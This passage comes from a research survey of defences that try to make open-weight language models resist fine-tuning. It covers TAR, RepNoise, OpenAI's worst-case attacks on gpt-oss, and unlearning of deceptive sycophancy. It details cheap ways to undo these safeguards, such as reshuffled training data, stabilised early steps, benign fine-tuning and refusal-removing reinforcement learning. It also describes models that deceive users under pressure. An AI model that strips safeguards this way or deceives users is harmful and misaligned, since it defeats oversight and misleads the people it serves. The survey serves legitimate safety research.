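In the original experiments, TAR was far better at preventing the recovery of removed knowledge than at preserving refusal. After attack, the TAR-defended biology model's above-chance score was 22% of the undefended model's, while the TAR-defended refusal model complied with harmful requests 88% as often as the undefended one.

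Tamirisa and colleagues report the refusal result inconsistently. Their text gives 61.7% for TAR and "above 77" for the other models, while their table gives 63.9% for TAR and 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. Even with the figures from the text, TAR's improvement on refusal is less than half the 35-point gap on biology.

The comparison somewhat favors the knowledge version, which went through 750 rounds of training against attacks, while the refusal version went through only 100. A longer run might have protected refusal better, though it might also have damaged the model more.

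TAR already lowered scores on unrelated academic subjects by 7.5 to 12.6 points. Reducing λ from 4 to 1 recovered most of the biology model's loss, bringing its score on those subjects to 62.5%, but its average biology score after an attack rose to 39.9%. When the model was trained with only TAR's first step, which has no simulated attacks, its biology score after real attacks was 61.6%, so nearly all of the resistance came from the simulated attacks.

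A second ablation suggests how TAR resists attacks. When Tamirisa and colleagues skipped the initial safeguard, the biology score started at 47.3% and fell to 35.5% after the attacks. Training on hazardous biology shouldn't lower that score unless it damages the model's general abilities. They confirm that where the hazardous score stays low after an attack, scores on other subjects are low too, and argue that this is a problem for the attacker. But it means that TAR, like SEAM, relies partly on the model losing general ability during harmful training.

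Customers can still fine-tune the model on unrelated material. Training the biology model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its hazardous biology score by only two points. But a customer whose data included hazardous biology could ruin the model by accident.

TAR's protection also depends on which attacks its training includes. An earlier version averaged 58.7% on biology after one type of attack that the training hadn't included. Adding a short version of that attack to the training lowered the average to 29.7%. As Tamirisa and colleagues argue, this is evidence that developers can patch weaknesses, but developers can patch only those found before release.

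### A refusal defence that tries to erase

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, approached refusal as if it were an unlearning problem. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove the information a model needs to produce harmful answers, so that fine-tuning has little to recover. Its loss has three terms:

*L* = *L*_harmless − β × *L*_harmful + α × *L*_noise.

The first term keeps harmless text easy to predict, and the second makes harmful answers hard to predict. *L*_noise measures, at every layer, how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise. As before, α and β set the balance between the terms.

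The argument for the third term comes from information theory. Let *X* be the harmful text going in, *Z* the activations it produces and *Y* the output. Because the output depends on the input only through the activations,

*I*(*X*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*),

where *I* is mutual information. If the activations look like the same random noise whatever the request, *I*(*X*; *Z*) is zero and the model has nothing to build a relevant answer from. The trouble is that this describes the activations at the time of release. As with RMU, noisy activations don't prove that the weights have lost anything.

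RepNoise looked very strong in its original tests, which fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates. A classifier then scored the harmfulness of the model's responses from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Without the noise term, RepNoise models scored as high as 0.77. Extra safety training on 10,000 refusals gave no protection, with scores between 0.74 and 0.76 after every attack.

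Other researchers reported much less favourable results for RepNoise. In Tamirisa and colleagues' own comparison, attackers succeeded against a RepNoise model 74.5% of the time, slightly more often than against a model with ordinary refusal training, although the RepNoise model was disadvantaged by its older base model.

### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested both defences, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the published models and began with the original code and settings, changing only the order of the attacker's training data, which they reshuffled for each run. The original tests had used a fixed order for RepNoise, and a software fault had limited the variety of orders for TAR.

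With five runs per attack, that change was enough to break both RepNoise and TAR. At two of the three training speeds, the worst RepNoise run was about as harmful as the undefended model. For TAR, the retest repeated three of the original attacks on the biology model, each 1,000 steps long. The original paper had reported no recovery for two of them and recovery to about 45% for the third. **In the retest, the best of five runs passed 60% for all three attacks**, compared with about 71% for the undefended model.

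An attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Qi and colleagues estimate that a typical attack on TAR takes about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which one modern data-centre processor could do in roughly an hour. Five attempts would probably cost less than $50.

Attacks rebuilt with a standard training library broke both defences more consistently. Some of the original attacks on TAR had failed because the first few training steps produced enormous gradients, which changed the weights so much that they ruined the model. Adjusting the training to avoid this early instability brought back most of the knowledge every time, with almost no extra computation. This fits the theoretical result that an informed attacker can restore normal training speed.

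Tamirisa and colleagues had already found that a common, less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning largely defeated TAR, but only two of the 28 attacks they then reported used it, so the original average also obscured this weakness. Qi and colleagues argue that the worst result matters more for security than the mean, since attackers will choose whatever works.

About 75% of the test questions for RepNoise also appeared in the data used to build the defence and to attack it, so the original experiment was a poor test of how the defence handles new requests. The original attack also partly trained the model to predict the questions and padding, which probably made the attack weaker than it looked.

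Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on text covering knowledge it was supposed to keep, and it still regained most of its hazardous biology score. They fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, and it largely went back to answering harmful questions. In both cases the training data didn't contain what returned, so the original method can't have removed it.

Qi and colleagues recovered removed knowledge from an early version of the TAR model without fine-tuning it. The model scored about 25% on the biology exam in the usual format, but above 45% when they asked the same questions in its normal chat format and read its written answers. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to hazardous biology accidentally included in the text the model was trained to keep, and a second version no longer had the weakness.

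But the second version was overcautious and often produced gibberish when asked basic questions such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on grade-school maths problems, down from 74.4% for the undefended model, and 21.1% on programming problems, down from 54.7%. The original evaluation did not reveal this because it relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, where the drop was only about ten points.

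Protecting removed knowledge also weakened refusal. The undefended model gave fully harmful responses to 4.3% of the requests in one standard test. The second TAR version, trained to forget biology, did so for 18.8%, and the first version for 29.9%. Qi and colleagues suspect that the long additional training partly undid the model's earlier refusal training. A developer who wants both safeguards therefore has to test both after every change.

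Most of TAR's large advantage on knowledge therefore disappeared. An attacker who brought the biology score back to 60% would have recovered about three quarters of what TAR had removed. Qi and colleagues tested only the knowledge version, because the refusal version's original benefit was marginal, so their results don't show whether the gap between the goals would have remained under equally strong attacks on both. TAR still offers some resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed that it withstood as many as 5,000 steps. After correcting the shuffling fault, they found that the biology model resisted consistently for 500 steps but unpredictably by 1,000. Later tests have also ranked TAR among the stronger defences for both goals, though usually with heavy damage to the model.

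RepNoise has remained unreliable. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) reran it with three random seeds, which set the random choices in a run. In one setting, its harmfulness scores out of 100 were 9.6, 46.2 and 42.2. BECON, a rival defence, scored between 32.9 and 34.3 with the same seeds. Judged on the first seed alone, RepNoise would have seemed more than three times as good as BECON, but their average scores were almost equal.

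### Biology and refusal in the same model family

Rosati and colleagues compared the two safeguards more directly in their 2026 paper on the limits of slowing training. They attacked both in Llama-3.1-8B models that had no defence against tampering. In one experiment, they retrained a model that had unlearned hazardous biology through ELM, which trains a model to respond to a subject as if it knew little about it. In the other, they trained a model on harmful questions and answers to undo its refusals. Each attack ended when the model's score passed 60%.

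The table gives the average number of steps over three runs. The last column, from the same paper, shows how long a model that had never unlearned biology took to pass 60% on the exam:

| Training speed | Restoring unlearned biology | Undoing refusal | Biology, never unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slowest** | 120 | 293 | 93 |
| **Second** | 33 | 96 | 30 |
| **Third** | 26 | 76 | 20 |
| **Fourth** | 26 | 63 | 20 |
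| **Fastest** | 33 | 40 | 10 |

At all five training speeds, restoring the removed biology knowledge took fewer steps than undoing refusal. Undoing refusal took two to three times as many steps at the four slower speeds, but at the fastest, the biology runs varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. Refusal is therefore not always the easier safeguard to reverse.

It isn't enough to reverse the ranking, partly because a score of 60% means different things in the two experiments. On the exam, it is the share of correct answers, while for refusal it is a harmfulness score, which may not get close to 100% even in a model that never refuses. In the 2024 tests of RepNoise, which used harmful questions from the same collection, the undefended model never scored above 0.74. If the 2026 experiment used a similar scale, a model would have to be close to its maximum harmfulness to reach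 60%.

Steps are also a crude unit, because two attacks with the same number of steps can involve very different amounts of text. Each step of the biology attack used about six exam questions, so 26 steps covered roughly 150. An exam question with its answer is much shorter than a full reply to a harmful request.

Both attacks also taught the models more than what the safeguard had removed. The last column shows that a model with its biology knowledge intact needed 10 to 93 steps to improve on the exam, and unlearning added only 3 to 27 steps. There is no matching column for refusal, but some of the 40 to 293 steps probably went into learning to write the kind of answer the scoring method rates as harmful. The 2023 attack on Llama-2 took only five steps, so an attacker with well-chosen examples and a lower target can be much faster.

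Most importantly, the biology knowledge in this comparison had only been suppressed, using ELM, which was among the least resistant methods in the sweep described earlier. The filtered model in that sweep needed about 126 steps at the fastest speed, compared with 40 for refusal. At the next speed, it needed more than 510, compared with 63. These figures aren't strictly comparable either, because the filtered model was smaller and less capable. Still, taken together, the results suggest that refusal is harder to undo than weak unlearning but easier to undo than filtering.

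Rosati and colleagues also ran both attacks against their own rescaling defence. With a multiplier of 2,500, every attempt to relearn biology broke the model. Some attempts to undo refusal didn't break the model even with a multiplier of 10,000, but all of them failed at 1,000,000, the next setting tested. This may be because undoing a refusal takes such a small change that training sometimes finishes before the instability ruins the model. That would fit the counting argument, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

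### What OpenAI gained from attacking its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) distinguished two ways of doing this, removing the model's refusals and training it to be better at biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

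Refusal was easy to remove. A short stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on them fell to nearly 0%. With a little tuning, the model kept its general ability.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including public question sets such as WMDP, internal datasets, and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. A novice would lack the expertise to assemble some of this material. The model did much better on several biology tests, but they attribute most of the improvement to the missing refusals and the browser.

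The effect of refusal is clearest on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the attack, it scored higher than human experts, who got roughly 20%. Refusal was mainly what had kept its score near zero, so the model must already have had much of the relevant ability. The attacked model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, a task the released model hadn't been refusing and for which the attackers had specifically made training data.

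The browser matters for the comparison because, like a paper pasted into the prompt, it supplies knowledge that filtering and unlearning can't remove.

The cybersecurity results differed because gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so there was no refusal to remove. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 security puzzles, and its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, by no more than chance could explain. None of the other methods added more than four percentage points. In simulated computer networks, every version scored zero unless it had hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or giving up on promising approaches, which a few more puzzles wouldn't fix.

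The attacked model did worse on most of OpenAI's tests than o3, which was one of the company's leading closed models at the time, and about as well as o3 on an outside group's biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the model had not reached the "High" level of biological or cyber risk, even after training with OpenAI's own methods. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

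Removing refusal took few resources and released ability the model already had, whereas adding new ability took many and achieved less. This supports the general argument for removing knowledge, but only indirectly, because Wallace and colleagues were trying to push the model beyond what it knew, not to restore knowledge that a developer had removed.

Wallace and colleagues checked the effect of a mild form of filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets. It hadn't made this reduction for o4-mini, a model with similar general ability. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models performed about equally well on biology. Halving some of the data evidently did little, which isn't surprising because this was milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which removed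 everything its filter flagged. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. They also say that putting the filtered documents back could produce further gains, but they didn't test this.

The study tests one model against the attackers OpenAI could imagine in mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open-weight models could reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace. An attacker might then only need to remove such a model's refusals.

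### Unlearning a disposition

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to remove an unwanted disposition, unlike refusal, which developers want to keep. Some models answer a plain question correctly but agree with a user's mistaken belief when instructed to keep the user happy. Because these models still have the correct knowledge, unlearning has to remove the habit of contradicting it under pressure rather than a fact.

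They worked with two reasoning models of 32 billion parameters, QwQ and a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They asked each question once with the pressure and once without, and kept the cases where the model's answer changed from true to false. Then they trained the model to give its own unpressured answer even under pressure:

*L* = −log *P*(honest reasoning and answer | question, pressure).

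This nearly eliminated the deception but made the models ignore their instructions more generally. When asked to keep a surprise secret, for example, QwQ did so in 2 of 30 cases, down from 27. An improved method, PACT, adds a short passage to the reasoning in which the model notes the pressure and decides not to follow it. It also trains the model on legitimate instructions. PACT reduced deception from 66.6% to 1.0% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in the other model, and both still followed ordinary instructions about as well as before.

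The deception came back after very little training. The table gives the share of unseen questions on which an automatic check flagged the answer as deceptive:

| | QwQ, simpler method | QwQ, PACT | R1-based model, simpler method | R1-based model, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before unlearning** | 71.1% | 71.1% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| **After unlearning** | 1.1% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| **After 10 examples from the unlearning data** | 65.2% | 59.3% | 82.5% | 78.6% |
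| **After 10 examples the unlearning never used** | 78.8% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |

With 25 examples, QwQ under the simpler method reached 85.7%, well above its starting level. The automatic check overstates the recovery, because a judge confirmed only 52% of the flagged answers after the first kind of attack and 61% to 69% after the second. The rates for the second kind still imply deceptive answers to about half of the unseen questions.

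Ten examples can't cover hundreds of other questions, so the models must have either learned a general habit or recovered one. To find out which, Tang and Khanna trained the original models on the same ten examples and looked at the questions on which those models had not been deceptive under pressure. The examples produced deception on only 44% and 31% of those questions. This suggests that the models recovered the habit more than they learned it anew, although these may also be the questions on which deception is hardest to induce.

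Much like refusal training, this training was easy to reverse, even though it was called "unlearning". Tang and Khanna also found, using probes, that the models still detected the pressure after unlearning but cancelled its effect in the later layers. A few training steps could reverse this small correction.

Harmless fine-tuning hardly affected the removal, whereas ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusal. After 100 steps of training on the models' own honest answers, the flagged rate under the simpler method was 2.2% for QwQ and 5.8% for the other model.

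Tang and Khanna also tried a TAR-style defence, which rehearses the attack while training the model to stay honest. After an attack with ten examples, the flagged rate was only 4.0% for QwQ and 10.7% for the other model. But the defence failed on QwQ at 25 examples, and training faster than in the rehearsals brought the rates back up to 72.9% and 49.5%. The hardened models were also even less responsive to their instructions. QwQ's reasoning mentioned the user in nearly every case before unlearning, but in only 7% of cases after this defence.
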